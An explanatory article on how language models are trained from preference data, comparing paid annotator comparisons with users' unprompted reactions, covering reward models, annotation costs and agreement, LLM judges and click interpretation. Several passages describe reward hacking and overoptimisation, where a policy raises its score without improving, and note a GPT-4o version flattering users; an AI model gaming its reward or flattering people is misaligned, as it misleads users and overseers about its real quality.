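# Training AI on feedback that users give without being asked

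## Feedback that is asked for and feedback that is not

A large language model starts out as a program that continues text. Developers turn it into an assistant through further training, much of which relies on human judgments about which answers are better. They mostly ask for these judgments, paying people to read two answers and pick one. People who use the finished assistant also react to its answers without being asked. They complain, repeat themselves, paste a paragraph into an email, or close the window. Each reaction carries some information about whether the answer was any good, and developers can train on it.

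Solicited feedback is a judgment that someone gives because they were asked for it. Unsolicited feedback is anything users do or write during their own task that indicates how good an answer is. Web search engines have learned from unsolicited feedback for more than two decades. The practice is newer and more disputed for language models.

### How a model learns from judgments

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025), a textbook on the method, gives an example of how further training changes a model's responses. Given the opening "The president of the united states in 2006 was", a large model without this training named George W. Bush, then went on to the governor of Florida, internet gambling law and the Gregorian calendar. A model with the training answered in two sentences.

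Some of that change comes from imitating good answers. The rest comes from preferences, and the standard method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which begins with people comparing answers. For OpenAI's paper *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), about 80 contractors on an hourly wage read Reddit posts, each with two summaries, and picked the summary they thought better. OpenAI released over 64,000 of these choices with the paper. Records of which answers people judged better are called preference data.

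Next, the developers train a reward model, a second model that predicts how much people would like an answer and expresses the prediction as a single score. A formula named after the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry links scores to choices. If r(A) and r(B) are the scores of two answers, the probability that a person prefers A is

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−d)), where d = r(A) − r(B).

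Suppose a user asks for a dinner that takes under 30 minutes, and the reward model gives a 25-minute stir-fry a score of 2 and a 45-minute traybake a score of 1. The difference is 1, so the formula predicts that people will choose the stir-fry about 73% of the time. Scores of 12 and 11 would give the same prediction, because the formula uses only the difference. In training, the penalty for each comparison is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the person's actual choice, which here is 0.31 for the stir-fry and 1.31 for the traybake. The algorithm adjusts the reward model to make the total penalty small.

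The next step is reinforcement learning, in which the model learns by trial and score. Researchers call the model in training the policy, meaning a rule that assigns probabilities to possible answers. The policy produces answers to a batch of prompts, the reward model scores them, and the algorithm makes high-scoring answers more probable. OpenAI added a penalty for drifting far from the starting model. The penalty was justified because when the team optimized the policy more strongly for the score, the contractors eventually found the summaries worse. The reward model had been trained on only a small number of comparisons from a narrow range of summaries, and a policy can find answers that score well without being good. Reward hacking means raising the measured reward in a way that misses what the reward was meant to measure.

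A milder form of the problem also appeared in the successful models. The contractors tended to prefer longer summaries, and the policies came to write the longest ones the task allowed. Controlling for length cut the preference for one model's summaries over human-written ones from 70% to 65%, so most of the gain did not come from length. But a policy learns its judges' biases along with their standards, and there is no reason to expect this to be different when the judges are users.

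Direct preference optimisation, which became popular in late 2023, uses neither a separate reward model nor reinforcement learning. It trains the model directly on pairs of chosen and rejected answers, widening the gap in probability between the two relative to a frozen copy of the starting model.

Preference training is now one part of a longer process. Lambert places it between imitation of good answers and reinforcement learning on tasks where a program can check the result, such as mathematics. Preference training covers qualities that no program can easily check, such as tone or whether a reply was useful to the user. Language models known as LLM judges now do some of the judging by choosing the better of two answers, though Lambert notes that the leading laboratories still treat human preference data as a competitive advantage.

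The mathematics works for any comparison, whoever made it. But in ordinary use the user normally sees only one answer, so no rejected alternative is on record. Anyone who wants to train on the user's reaction has to decide whether it was favourable and, for methods that need pairs, find something to compare the answer with.

### Two distinctions

Whether feedback is solicited depends on who started it. Feedback is explicit when the user states a judgment, and implicit when other people have to infer one from the user's behaviour. Both solicited and unsolicited feedback can be explicit or implicit.

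| | Explicit | Implicit |
|---|---|---|
| **Solicited** | A paid worker marks one of two summaries as better | Researchers record a recruited worker's mouse and gaze as the worker reads an answer |
| **Unsolicited** | A user writes "that's wrong" | A user copies the answer, or leaves |

The top right cell is the unusual one. For *Your Mouse and Eyes Secretly Leak Your Preference*, Chang, Gomez and colleagues (2026) collected this kind of feedback from 59 workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs. With the workers' consent, a website logged where they pointed the mouse and, through a webcam, where they looked, about ten times a second. The workers also stated which answers they preferred, so the researchers could check the preferences they had inferred from the logs.

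Thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings are solicited, explicit feedback. They can look spontaneous because users don't have to press the buttons, but the buttons are a request that stays on the screen. *Beyond Turing* (2019), an early proposal for judging chatbots by their users' reactions, describes the icons as a way to ask for the user's opinion. ChatGPT also solicits explicit feedback when it occasionally shows two answers and invites the user to choose one.

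Users rarely give feedback when asked. *Reading Between the Lines* (Nam, Salawa and Chandra, 2025) examined the logs of 372 developers who used a coding assistant inside Google and found thumbs ratings on 0.6% of turns. Members of the public who tried the chatbot described in *BlenderBot 3* (2022) gave feedback more often, liking between 3.4% and 4.0% of its turns and marking about 3% as bad. In the survey behind *Constraining Participation* (2024), not knowing that they could submit feedback accounted for 34.6% of people's reasons for not doing so.

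Researchers use the word "implicit" for different cells of the table. Chang and colleagues use it for the mouse and gaze data of recruited workers. *Unbiased Reward Modeling from Implicit Feedback for LLM Alignment* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) uses it for clicks, copies and skips in a product's logs. *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions* (Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues, 2026) applies it to the messages that users write back, including those that say outright that the answer failed. *Naturally Occurring Feedback is Common, Extractable and Useful* (Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend, 2024) calls a reply like "that's wrong" explicit and keeps "implicit" for cases such as a user who silently moves on to the next question. *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (Liu, Zhang and Choi, 2025) adopts Don-Yehiya and colleagues' categories but calls all of them implicit.

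A safer name for the replies is naturally occurring feedback, which means unsolicited feedback in the text of a user's next message. It can be explicit or implicit, and rephrasing is a borderline case. Don-Yehiya and colleagues count it as explicit because it is visible in the text, but a user who merely asks again hasn't stated a judgment, so someone still has to infer one.

The two distinctions matter because asking for feedback and inferring it cause different errors. Asking affects who answers and in what frame of mind, and Liu and colleagues add that it can disrupt the user's work. Inferring risks misreading the user. An unprompted message like "that's wrong" avoids a good deal of both problems, which is much of its appeal, but it comes only from users who bother to write it.

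### One dinner, four reactions

Suppose that, in the earlier example of the user who wants a dinner in under 30 minutes, the assistant offers only the 45-minute traybake.

The most informative of the likely reactions is "that takes 45 minutes", because it identifies a specific fault that anyone can check against the request. Kleine Buening and colleagues observe that a model which has seen such a message can often correct its answer at once. The message gives no other feedback on the recipe, so the user may have loved or hated the idea of a traybake. Complaints can also be wrong. Nam and colleagues warn that a user may be frustrated by a correct answer that the user did not understand. This complaint can be checked against the cooking time, but many questions have no such objective check.

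The user might instead rephrase the request as "a quick dinner, 30 minutes at most including prep". That suggests the recipe was unsuitable, and the added words hint at why. If the second message were "a quick dinner with chicken", it would be much harder to interpret. Perhaps the traybake was too slow, or perhaps the user has just remembered what is in the fridge and is making a new request. Someone who sees only the second message cannot tell that it is a second attempt, so they need to see the whole conversation.

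If the user copies the recipe anyway, a log of clicks and copies records a success. Wang and colleagues' method assumes that users copy an answer only when they like it. That will often be true, since the user may have decided that 45 minutes is fine or be saving the recipe for Sunday. But the user may also have missed the cooking time and notice it only when cooking. In either case, the answer broke the one condition in the request, and a developer who rewards the copy also rewards breaking it. A copy is evidence that the user wanted the text for something, but not that the answer was right.

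Every conversation ends with the user leaving, which is the hardest behavior to interpret because the user may be satisfied or may have given up. Wang and colleagues point out that not copying an answer doesn't prove dislike, since people can read a useful answer and use it without copying it. The probability that a user takes a visible action, such as copying or rating, regardless of what they think of the answer, is called propensity. It varies with the task. People often copy a good factual answer into their notes but hardly ever copy small talk, however much they enjoyed it.

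Suppose that 60 out of every 100 users like each of two answers, and that only users who like an answer copy it. If the propensity to copy is one half for the first answer, 30 users copy it, and 30 of the 70 who don't copy it also liked it. If the propensity is one in twenty for the second answer, 3 users copy it, and 57 of the other 97 also liked it. A count of copies would make the first answer look ten times better than the second, even though they are equally good.

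A paid rater comparing the two recipes would correctly pick the stir-fry, but the rater has only the request to go on. The user also knows how hungry the children are and whether the 30-minute limit was strict. Unsolicited feedback comes from the user, though it usually includes only part of what the user knows.

### From search clicks to the self-feeding chatbot

Chang and colleagues trace the practice to recommender systems and search engines, citing work from 1998 and 2002. Engineers treated a click on a result as a sign that it was relevant and trained their rankings on millions of clicks, even though people click on top results partly because they are at the top. The method did not carry over directly to chatbots, because their users seldom get links and seldom click the ones they get, but a user's next message can serve as feedback instead.

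*Learning from Dialogue after Deployment* (Hancock, Bordes and colleagues, 2019) describes an early system, built at Stanford and Facebook, that used unsolicited feedback. Its "self-feeding" chatbot made small talk and estimated after each message how satisfied its partner was. When the estimate was above a threshold, the system stored the partner's message as an example of what a person would say at that point, for the bot to imitate later. When it was below, the bot asked "Oops! Sorry. What should I have said instead?" and the system stored the reply. The system therefore used unsolicited feedback to decide when to ask for feedback.

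Detecting complaints in users' replies worked well, because it is easier to recognise a reply like "What are you talking about?" than to predict a mistake. A classifier with 1,000 training examples scored 0.84 on a scale that combines missed complaints with false alarms, where 1 is perfect. Predicting mistakes from the bot's uncertainty about what to say scored 0.56 at best.

The researchers then tested whether the bot could pick the right next line from 20 candidates. A bot trained on 20,000 examples from conversations between people was right 30.3% of the time. Adding 60,000 stored messages and 60,000 corrections raised that to 39.7%. When the bot started with 131,000 human examples, the same additions raised its accuracy only from 44.7% to 46.3%. Adding 20,000 corrections helped about as much as adding 60,000 stored messages, which came from partners who seemed content.

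Two details limit how far the findings apply to present-day assistants. First, the bot was "deployed" to crowdworkers whom the researchers had told to chat naturally, rather than to members of the public using it for their own purposes. Second, imitating the partner makes sense in small talk, where both sides play the same part, but a person who asks an assistant for a recipe is not demonstrating how to write one. An assistant has to learn from what the user's reply implies about its answer. Hancock and colleagues tried a crude version of this by training the bot to imitate its own lines when the partner seemed satisfied, and accuracy fell from 30.3% to 22.7%. Their model was small and chose lines from a list, and later methods are very different, but the result suggests that apparent satisfaction may be a poor guide to what a model should repeat.

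Supporters of learning from users can point to the scale of the feedback. Nam and colleagues detected sentiment in about 8% of developers' turns, more than 13 times as many as had a thumbs-up or thumbs-down rating. Users are also doing real tasks and know things about their own needs that no outside judge knows. Critics answer that the signal is noisy. Liu and colleagues got mixed results from training on it and found users praising models for complying with harmful requests. People who react may also differ from people who stay silent. A model that learns to please users may learn to flatter them, as a version of OpenAI's GPT-4o did in 2025. Users could also give misleading reactions on purpose, or object to the model learning from them at all. Researchers still need to test whether users' reactions, after correction for bias, improve a model beyond what paid comparisons and LLM judges already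 provide, and what burdens or risks this places on users.

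## Collecting preference data by asking, and what it costs

Users' unprompted reactions are worth the effort only if they add something to the data a developer can buy, which is usually a set of paid comparisons. The steps for collecting these comparisons are similar across projects, and the choices at each step affect what the model later learns.

### From prompt to label

Collecting preference data begins with prompts. The contractors who worked on InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, wrote the earliest ones themselves, because customers seldom gave OpenAI's older models plain instructions. Most later prompts came from customers who had tried the models on a test page, which displayed a notice that their data might be used for training. OpenAI took at most 200 prompts from each customer and filtered out personal details, according to *Training language models to follow instructions with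 human feedback* (2022). For its open dataset, Nvidia used public collections of real ChatGPT conversations, which it sampled by topic and complexity, or by language, to get a broad mix (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, *HelpSteer3-Preference*, 2025).

Models then write the answers. Each pair in Nvidia's dataset came from two different models out of a pool of 17. OpenAI instead asked its contractors to rank between four and nine answers at once. A ranking of K answers contains K(K − 1)/2 pairs, so four answers give 6 comparisons and nine give 36. But pairs from one ranking are closely related, so they are less useful than the same number of separate examples. When OpenAI shuffled them together as if they were separate, the reward model overfitted: it learned the particular answers instead of what made them better.

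Guidelines define "better" for the annotators who compare answers. Nvidia's annotators scored each answer on five qualities. They then chose one of six verdicts, from "response 1 is much better" to "response 2 is much better", or declared neither answer valid, and explained the choice in 10 to 50 words. Those who judged code also had to check that it had enough comments and followed an established style. Nvidia's annotators could use a search engine but not a chatbot. Skywork AI, a Chinese company, also calls its result human annotation, but its rules were different. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (Liu, Zeng and colleagues, 2025), which describes the company's reward models, reports that annotators had to look up factual claims and could consult language models as long as they made the final decision themselves.

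Most projects ask for comparisons because people use rating scales differently, so one person's 4 can be another's 3. But a choice alone doesn't record how much better the preferred answer was, which is why Nvidia asked for that too. For audio, *Same Words, Different Judgments* (2026), a study of preferences in text and speech, recommends continuous ratings. Listeners hear the answers one after the other and the order sways them, and researchers can't correct for that afterwards if they only have the choice.

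Recruitment usually includes a test. *HREF* (2024), a benchmark of how well models follow instructions, gave 50 native English speakers with degrees ten pairs of responses in which one was obviously better. They had to get at least nine right, and 16 people made the final team. *HPSv3* (2025), which collected preferences between images, required 16 correct answers out of 20 on pairs that professional artists had already judged. OpenAI also looked for people who could recognise harmful output, and it answered annotators' questions in a shared chat room throughout the project.

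Quality checks continue after the judging. Nvidia collected three to five judgments on each pair and kept the three that agreed most. It dropped the pair if those three differed widely or if anyone had called both answers invalid. *HPSv3* collected 9 to 19 judgments per pair and trained only on pairs with a confidence above 95%.

Buyers who skip such checks risk paying for padding. *大模型数据的隐秘江湖* (2026), from the Chinese business site 虎嗅 (Huxiu), describes a 5-million-yuan order that was subcontracted several times, until the price per item fell to 1.5 to 3 yuan. The first 5% of the data was carefully labeled and the other 95% was padding, so a buyer who inspected only the start of the delivery would have found nothing wrong.

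### How often annotators agree

Two people who follow the same guidelines still disagree about a quarter of the time. InstructGPT's contractors agreed with each other on 72.6% of comparisons, and a separate group that had produced no training data agreed on 77.3%. Chance agreement would be 50%. More recent figures are both higher and lower. Agreement in *HREF* averaged 67%, ranging from about 60% to 74% depending on the kind of task. In *Human or Synthetic?* (Banerjee, Mendes and colleagues, 2026), two members of the research team judged the same 50 pairs for each of two tasks. They agreed on 80% of pairs when judging helpfulness and 60% when judging summaries.

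Wang, Zeng and colleagues report a much higher figure for Nvidia's data, a Cohen's kappa of 0.89. Kappa measures agreement beyond chance, with 0 for chance and 1 for perfect agreement. The two judges in *Human or Synthetic?* scored 0.58 and 0.21. But Nvidia calculated its figure after removing the outlying judgments and the most disputed pairs, and it used a version of kappa that hardly penalises small differences. The 0.89 measures how consistent the finished dataset is, and is a poor guide to how often two people would agree on a new pair.

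Pooling several people's judgments makes a label more reliable. Suppose that one answer in each pair really is better and that each person independently spots it 83% of the time. Two people then agree with probability 0.83² + 0.17², or about 72%. A majority of three is right 92% of the time, but it agrees with a fourth person only 78% of the time, because the fourth person also makes mistakes. OpenAI's *Learning to summarize from human feedback* reports almost the same figures, with pooling three contractors' choices raising their agreement with the researchers from 72% to 77%. Pooling also tripled the cost of each label, so InstructGPT's developers left most comparisons to a single contractor.

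Some pairs are much harder to judge than others, so the assumption of equal, independent errors is too simple. In the summarisation project, agreement ranged from about 65% for the least proficient contractors on the hardest pairs to about 85% for the most proficient on the easiest. *Same Words, Different Judgments* uses AI ratings to identify easy prompts, which can be given to fewer people. Where the AI ratings put the answers far apart, a single human rating matched the whole panel's winner on 76–78% of prompts, compared with 49–52% where the AI ratings were closest. Assigning two people instead of three to the easy prompts cut annotation costs by about a third on the prompts sorted this way.

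Removing disputed pairs, as Nvidia did, makes the reward model's training data more consistent. It also removes many of the cases in which reasonable people want different things, so a model trained on the remaining pairs has less information to use when a user has an unusual preference.

### Sizes and prices

Documented datasets range from under ten thousand comparisons to more than a million. Meta collected one of the largest, with about 1.4 million comparisons, for the chat version of Llama 2 (Touvron, Martin and colleagues, *Llama 2*, 2023).

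| Dataset | Size | How people judged it |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI summaries (2020) | Over 64,000 comparisons | About 80 contractors |
| InstructGPT (2022) | Rankings for 33,000 prompts | About 40 contractors, mostly one judgment each |
| Llama 2 (2023) | About 1.4 million comparisons | Paid annotators, in weekly batches |
| HelpSteer2-Preference (2024) | 9,125 comparisons | Three to five judgments each |
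| HelpSteer3-Preference (2025) | 40,476 comparisons | Over 6,400 annotators, three to five judgments each |
| HPSv3, images (2025) | 1.17 million comparisons | Mostly 9 to 19 judgments each |

Published prices for an ordinary human judgment range from about $0.10 to $1.55. Liu, Zeng and colleagues paid $0.10 to $0.70 per pair. Their annotators, fewer than 20 people, completed 2,000 to 3,000 pairs a week. *Balancing the Budget* (2025) puts a human annotation at $0.50 to $1.00, and *Alignment Data Map for Efficient Preference Data Selection and Diagnosis* (2025) uses $0.67. Banerjee and colleagues estimate $1.30 to $1.55.

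Several of these numbers are less reliable than they look. Both 2025 papers take theirs from earlier work, in one case from 2021. Banerjee and colleagues divided the cost of a 2022 Anthropic project, at least $60,000, by the number of conversations it produced. Crowdworkers in that project were trying to provoke a model into harmful answers, which is a different task from comparing two recipes.

Experts cost far more. In October 2026, recruiters for AI labs were advertising $400 an hour for attorneys, according to PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (2026).

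The best evidence of what laboratories spend in total comes from their suppliers. Mercor, which hires professionals to write and grade training material, had revenue of $614 million in the first half of 2026. About 91% of it, some $560 million, came from companies that build foundation models. *OpenAI、Anthropic背后的AI“数据工厂”* (茄子, 2026) relays these figures from The Information, which had seen a financial document. Mercor was also growing quickly, and said in July that its annual recurring revenue had reached $2 billion (Lazarus, 2026, *AI unicorn Mercor acquires Deeptune after founder Brendan Foody backed the startup*). A competitor, Surge AI, had revenue of about $1.2 billion in 2024, according to a Forbes report that 虎嗅 cites. *Reports Link U.S. Data Vendors to Chinese AI Lab Training* (EconoTimes) relays a Forbes estimate that China's six largest AI laboratories spend about $500 million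 a year with American data-labelling firms. All these sums include work other than preference comparisons, such as expert-written answers, model evaluation and simulated tasks.

For example, a company might want comparisons on 10,000 everyday prompts, with three judgments on each. It hires annotators through a supplier that pays them $16 an hour, the rate in *HREF*. Mercor pays about two-thirds of its revenue to its contractors. If the supplier does the same, it charges the company $24 an hour. Each judgment takes five minutes, so an annotator makes 12 an hour, at $2 each. Each prompt then costs $6, and the project costs $60,000. If quality checks discard one prompt in ten, 9,000 comparisons remain, at $6.67 each.

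If the prompts are legal questions, the annotators are attorneys who are paid $400 an hour and need perhaps 20 minutes for each comparison. With the same markup, the company pays $600 an hour, which comes to $200 a judgment and $600 a prompt. Its $60,000 now covers 100 prompts, of which 90 pass the checks.

### Why more money buys less

The most obvious limit is the cost of expert judgment. As models improve, the questions on which they still need correction get harder, and fewer people can judge the answers, and they take longer to do it. An attorney costs 25 times as much per hour as a crowdworker and, on the budget's assumptions, makes a quarter as many judgments. Nvidia required annotators to have a relevant degree for science questions and work experience in software engineering for code. A user who asks a legal question at work may already have the expertise to judge the answer, and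 charges nothing for reacting to it.

Comparisons also go out of date. A reward model learns to tell apart the kinds of answers in its training data, but the policy soon produces different ones. Touvron and colleagues found that a reward model's accuracy can drop quickly on outputs from a newer policy, so Meta gathered fresh comparisons every week with its latest models. Data produced by the same version of the model that is being trained are called on-policy data, and keeping them current means paying annotators again for each version. Public datasets can't keep up with new models. Wang, Zeng and colleagues regard Anthropic's comparisons from 2022 as poor material by 2025 standards, partly because the answers came from weak models and the prompts were simple. Their own dataset, released in March 2025, uses models that were popular in August 2024.

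Paid annotators are also different people from the users, and they follow researchers' instructions. The contractors for InstructGPT were mostly English speakers living in the United States or Southeast Asia. They had to guess from the prompt alone what a customer had wanted, and they asked OpenAI's researchers about unclear cases. The InstructGPT paper concludes that the model was aligned to the preferences of the contractors and, through the instructions, of the researchers. A new group of contractors liked the resulting models about as much as the original group did, which suggests that the preferences were not peculiar to the original 40 people. But the new group came from the same suppliers, so the test could not show whether customers would agree.

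Researchers and the people they hire can understand a task differently. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), an early OpenAI project, researchers and hired labellers picked the same text only 38% of the time on one task and 46% on another, where guessing would have given 25%. Judgments can also vary with the firm that supplies the annotators. Nvidia used one firm for code, science and general questions, and its annotators mostly expressed clear preferences, while annotators from a second firm, which handled other languages, more often called an answer "slightly better". Wang, Zeng and colleagues suspect the firms' training explains the difference, though easier prompts could also explain it. *The Past, Present and Better Future of Feedback Learning* (Kirk, Bean and colleagues, 2023) surveyed 95 papers and concluded that it was still unclear how to collect feedback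 without bias, especially on subjective values.

The last limit, overoptimisation, appears when developers use the data. It is the form of reward hacking in which developers train a policy so hard against a fixed reward model that its score keeps rising while its real quality falls. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured it in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Collecting enough human judgments would have been too expensive, so they used a large "gold" reward model instead. They trained smaller "proxy" reward models on its comparison labels, optimised policies against the proxies, and scored the results with the gold model.

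They measured how far a policy had moved from its starting point by d, the square root of a standard statistical distance known as the KL divergence. One way to optimise is to sample n answers and keep the one with the highest proxy score. For this method, called best-of-n, the gold score followed

R(d) = d(α − βd),

and for reinforcement learning it followed

R(d) = d(α − β log d).

The constants α and β depend on the reward model. Roughly, α is how fast true quality improves at first, and β is how fast the proxy's errors reduce that improvement. With invented values of α = 1 and β = 0.25, true quality under best-of-n peaks at 1 when d = 2. By d = 4 the gain is gone, although the proxy score has kept rising. The peak was higher with larger proxies and with more comparisons. Below about 2,000 comparisons, proxies of any size barely beat guessing.

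The gold model was only a model, so the curves show the shape of the problem better than they show when real annotators would notice it. Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) later found the same rise and fall in direct preference optimisation and related methods, which have no separate reward model. Quality sometimes began to drop before training had gone through the data once. One partial remedy is to train several reward models and rely on the more pessimistic scores. In *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023) repeated Gao's experiment with a quarter of the labels deliberately wrong and found that this nearly eliminated the decline for best-of-n.

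Improving the reward model's test results does not reliably solve the problem. Liu, Zeng and colleagues compared 31 open reward models and found that gains on the most popular benchmark often brought no gain on seven newer ones. More and newer comparisons do help, but they require paying for expertise and constantly replacing old data. This is a large part of why feedback that users produce all the time anyway is attractive.

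### Cheaper ways of asking

Some people will compare answers for free. Visitors to Chatbot Arena, a public website that began in 2023, type any prompt, read answers from two unnamed models and vote before learning which models wrote them. *Chatbot Arena* (Chiang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) reports about 240,000 votes from 90,000 people in the site's first nine months. Experts who judged a sample of the same pairs agreed with the visitors 72% to 83% of the time, about as often as paid annotators agree with each other.

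Visitors get free access to the models, and each vote compares two answers, while a reaction in ordinary use applies to only one. But the visitors are self-selected, and many come to test models rather than to get something done. The site's public ranking also gives companies a reason to build models that appeal to its voters. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) found that Meta had privately tested 27 versions of its models there before releasing Llama 4. When a company tests many versions and publishes the best result, that result reflects luck as well as quality.

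Companies can also ask their existing users for feedback, usually with thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons. Few users press them, and the design of the request affects what those who do press them report. For *Designing the Future of User Feedback for Generative AI*, a joint study with eBay, Frik, Bernd and colleagues (2026) inspected 40 products with generative AI features. Eight had no way to give feedback. The other 32 almost always invited complaints, but much less often praise. The researchers then had 24 eBay specialists evaluate a selection of the products, and watched 13 eBay users try a prototype feedback form.

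When the users saw a thumbs icon below an AI feature, some thought they were rating the text just produced and others thought they were rating the whole feature. They interpreted the icon in even more ways when the feature returned both text and product listings. A thumbs-down in a log may therefore be about something the model didn't write.

Serious problems are the most likely to be missing from the ratings. Users asked to imagine an unhelpful answer went straight to the thumbs, but some of those asked to imagine a harmful one skipped them and looked for a way to report it. Many existing forms list complaints to tick. The lists always included the quality of the output, such as its relevance, accuracy or tone, but only sometimes harm, bias or offensive content. A company whose form doesn't mention harm could easily conclude from its ratings that harm is rare. Most of the products also didn't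 explain what would happen to the feedback, and some showed a privacy notice only after the user had submitted a vote.

Frik and colleagues recommend visible thumbs directly below the output, a label identifying what the user is rating, optional categories with a text box, and a separate way to report problems. The 13 users in their study reacted to imagined situations, and 38% of them used eBay's AI features less than once a year, so the study is better evidence of how people misread forms than of how often they would fill them in. Even if better design fixed the confusion about scope, the company would still have no second answer to compare with the one the user rated.

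The cheapest judge is another language model. Banerjee and colleagues had a small model write conversations and pairs of answers, and a larger one vote 32 times on each pair with the order of the answers shuffled. Each pair cost about one cent for helpfulness and two cents for summaries, nearly all of it for the votes. The earlier budget of $60,000 would buy almost 6 million of the one-cent pairs. The most powerful models can cost much more. *Annotation Quality in Aspect-Based Sentiment Analysis* (2026), which concerns labels for opinions in text and not preferences, estimates $0.36 per example for GPT-5.2 Pro, compared with £0.41 for three crowdworkers together.

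Banerjee and colleagues then compared what equal sums buy. They trained three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters on either human or AI-generated comparisons, and had an LLM judge compare the models' answers with reference answers. With AI-generated data, most of the improvement came within the first few hundred dollars. The same money bought 76 to 769 human comparisons, which had little effect. At $13,000, Nvidia's human data beat the best result from AI-generated data on helpfulness for two of the three models. On summaries, human data never matched AI-generated data. Splitting the money between the two sources generally did worse than spending it all on the better one.

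Adding more AI-generated data also stopped helping. One model's win rate on helpfulness dropped from 87.6% to 79.4% at the $1,000 level, while the share of its answers that broke off in mid-sentence rose from 5.5% to 17.5%. The extra labels probably added little new information because they came from one small generator and one judge. The experiment may also favour AI-generated data, since a language model judged the final results as well. The researchers compared that judge with two people on 50 pairs per task, and its choices matched theirs about as often as the two people's choices matched each other. This is reassuring, but the check was small.

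The worst data in the experiment came from human votes on Reddit. This helpfulness dataset treats a comment as better if it outscored an earlier comment on the same post. All three models scored lower after training on it than before. Reddit votes also reward jokes and visibility, and forum comments don't read like an assistant's answers. Nobody had asked these voters to judge helpfulness, so the result is an early reason for caution about inferring preferences from what people do for their own reasons.

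AI judges have known biases, including towards longer answers and answers in a particular position. GPT-4 also favours its own answers and those of models trained to resemble it, according to Wang, Zeng and colleagues. Shuffling the order of the answers deals with position bias, but repeated voting can't remove a bias that affects every vote in the same way. In Banerjee and colleagues' experiment, the labelling model's votes matched its own majority about 90% of the time, so the model was consistent, but people might not agree with it.

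Liu, Zeng and colleagues used human labels to guide the AI judges. Annotators carefully labelled a small set of comparisons. The team then looked for the kinds of pairs that their reward model got wrong, collected similar ones, and had several language models label these, using the nearest human-labelled pairs as examples. After eight rounds, they used automatic checks to extend the process to a pool of 40 million pairs, and they trained on 26 million of them. The largest of the resulting reward models beat every earlier open one on seven benchmarks, and tests with parts of the process removed showed that the human labels and the strict labelling protocol both contributed. On this evidence, human judgments are most valuable on the kinds of pairs the reward model gets wrong, and a developer needs far fewer of them than there are pairs in the final dataset.

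### What paid judgments still do better

A developer that pays people to judge responses can choose what they judge. It can have five people judge responses to the same prompt, ask software engineers about code, or order a thousand examples of something that users bring up once a month. If it suspects that judges are rewarding length, it can show them pairs of responses that are equally long. Users' reactions, by contrast, cover only what users happened to ask and how the current model answered.

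A paid comparison also includes an answer that the annotator read and rejected. A developer who has only a user's silence after the traybake recipe would have to generate a second recipe, such as a stir-fry, and guess which one the user would have preferred.

Asking annotators helps most when a good answer displeases the user. Someone who requests help with a scam will probably mark down a refusal, and may thank a model that complies. An annotator with written guidelines has no stake in the request and can prefer the refusal. The developer can also change the instructions it gives annotators, but it cannot give its users such instructions. OpenAI told InstructGPT's contractors to prioritize helpfulness to the user when they labelled training data, and truthfulness and harmlessness in the final evaluation.

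A paid project does not automatically produce safety data, however. Nvidia filtered out potentially unsafe prompts and answers before its annotators saw them, so its 40,476 comparisons are of little use for training a model when to refuse. Anthropic's $60,000 project paid people to look for harmful answers. It collected roughly 39,000 attempts, including many that a company would not want to wait for its users to make.

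## Reading preferences from clicks, copies, edits and attention

A log of ordinary use contains only what the user did, so a developer who wants to learn from it has to work out what else the user could have done. Copying an answer can be strong evidence that the answer was good, or no evidence at all, depending on the alternatives.

### Acts as choices

Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, gave this reasoning a general form. They wrote about robots, which can learn from people who push them aside or switch them off as well as from people who compare two movements. In each case they treat the act as a choice from a set of options, C, and assume that people tend to choose what they value more. If r(c) is the value of option c to the person, the probability that the person picks c is

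P(c) = e^(β·r(c)) / Σ e^(β·r(c′)), where the sum runs over every option c′ in C.

β measures how reliably people pick the best option. At β = 0 they choose at random, and when β is large they almost always choose the best. With two options and β = 1, this is the Bradley–Terry formula that reward models use. A paid comparison is easy to interpret because everyone knows what the options were. Switching off a robot is nearly as easy to interpret, because the person could stop it or let it continue and evidently preferred to stop it.

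A chatbot user's options are harder to list. Suppose that the user who asked for a quick dinner copies the traybake recipe, and that before the copy the developer thought it equally likely that the recipe suited the user and that it didn't. Copying a suitable recipe is worth 2 to the user, and copying an unsuitable one is worth −1. Leaving with nothing is worth 0, asking for another recipe is worth 1, and retyping the recipe by hand is worth one less than copying it. With β = 1, the formula gives these results:

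| What the user could have done | Chance of a copy if the recipe suits | Chance of a copy if it doesn't | Chance that the recipe suits, given a copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copy or leave | 88% | 27% | 77% |
| Copy, leave or ask for another recipe | 67% | 9% | 88% |
| Copy or retype by hand | 73% | 73% | 50% |

A log records a copy the same way whatever alternatives the user had, but the copy is stronger evidence of preference when the user passed up an attractive alternative. For example, if the only alternative to copying a recipe was to retype it, the copy shows that the user dislikes typing, and the developer learns nothing about the recipe.

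Jeon and colleagues warn that anyone who has to guess what options a person had may guess wrong. Freedman, Shah and Dragan (2021), in *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference*, give the example of a shopper who buys an expensive packet of peanuts because its flashy wrapping kept them from noticing a cheaper, larger one. A robot that assumes the shopper saw both packets will infer a taste for flashy wrapping, higher prices and fewer peanuts. In their simulations of robots crossing a grid, such mistakes usually did no harm, because the robot still chose an equally good route. But in the worst cases, the robot learned the opposite of what the person wanted. Similarly, if an AI's answer lists three recipes and the user copies the first without scrolling down, a developer who assumes the user read all three could wrongly infer that the user preferred it to the other two.

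Even praise depends on the user's expectations, which the system doesn't see. Jeon and colleagues cite experiments in which people rewarded or punished a robot based on how well it did compared with what they expected. A thumbs-down may therefore mean that the answer was worse than the user is used to, and a new user might have given it a thumbs-up.

### What clicks mean in web search

In *Accurately Interpreting Clickthrough Data as Implicit Feedback*, Joachims, Granka and colleagues (2005) used an eye-tracker to record which search results Cornell undergraduates looked at while answering ten questions with Google. The students looked at the first two results almost equally often, but clicked the first far more often.

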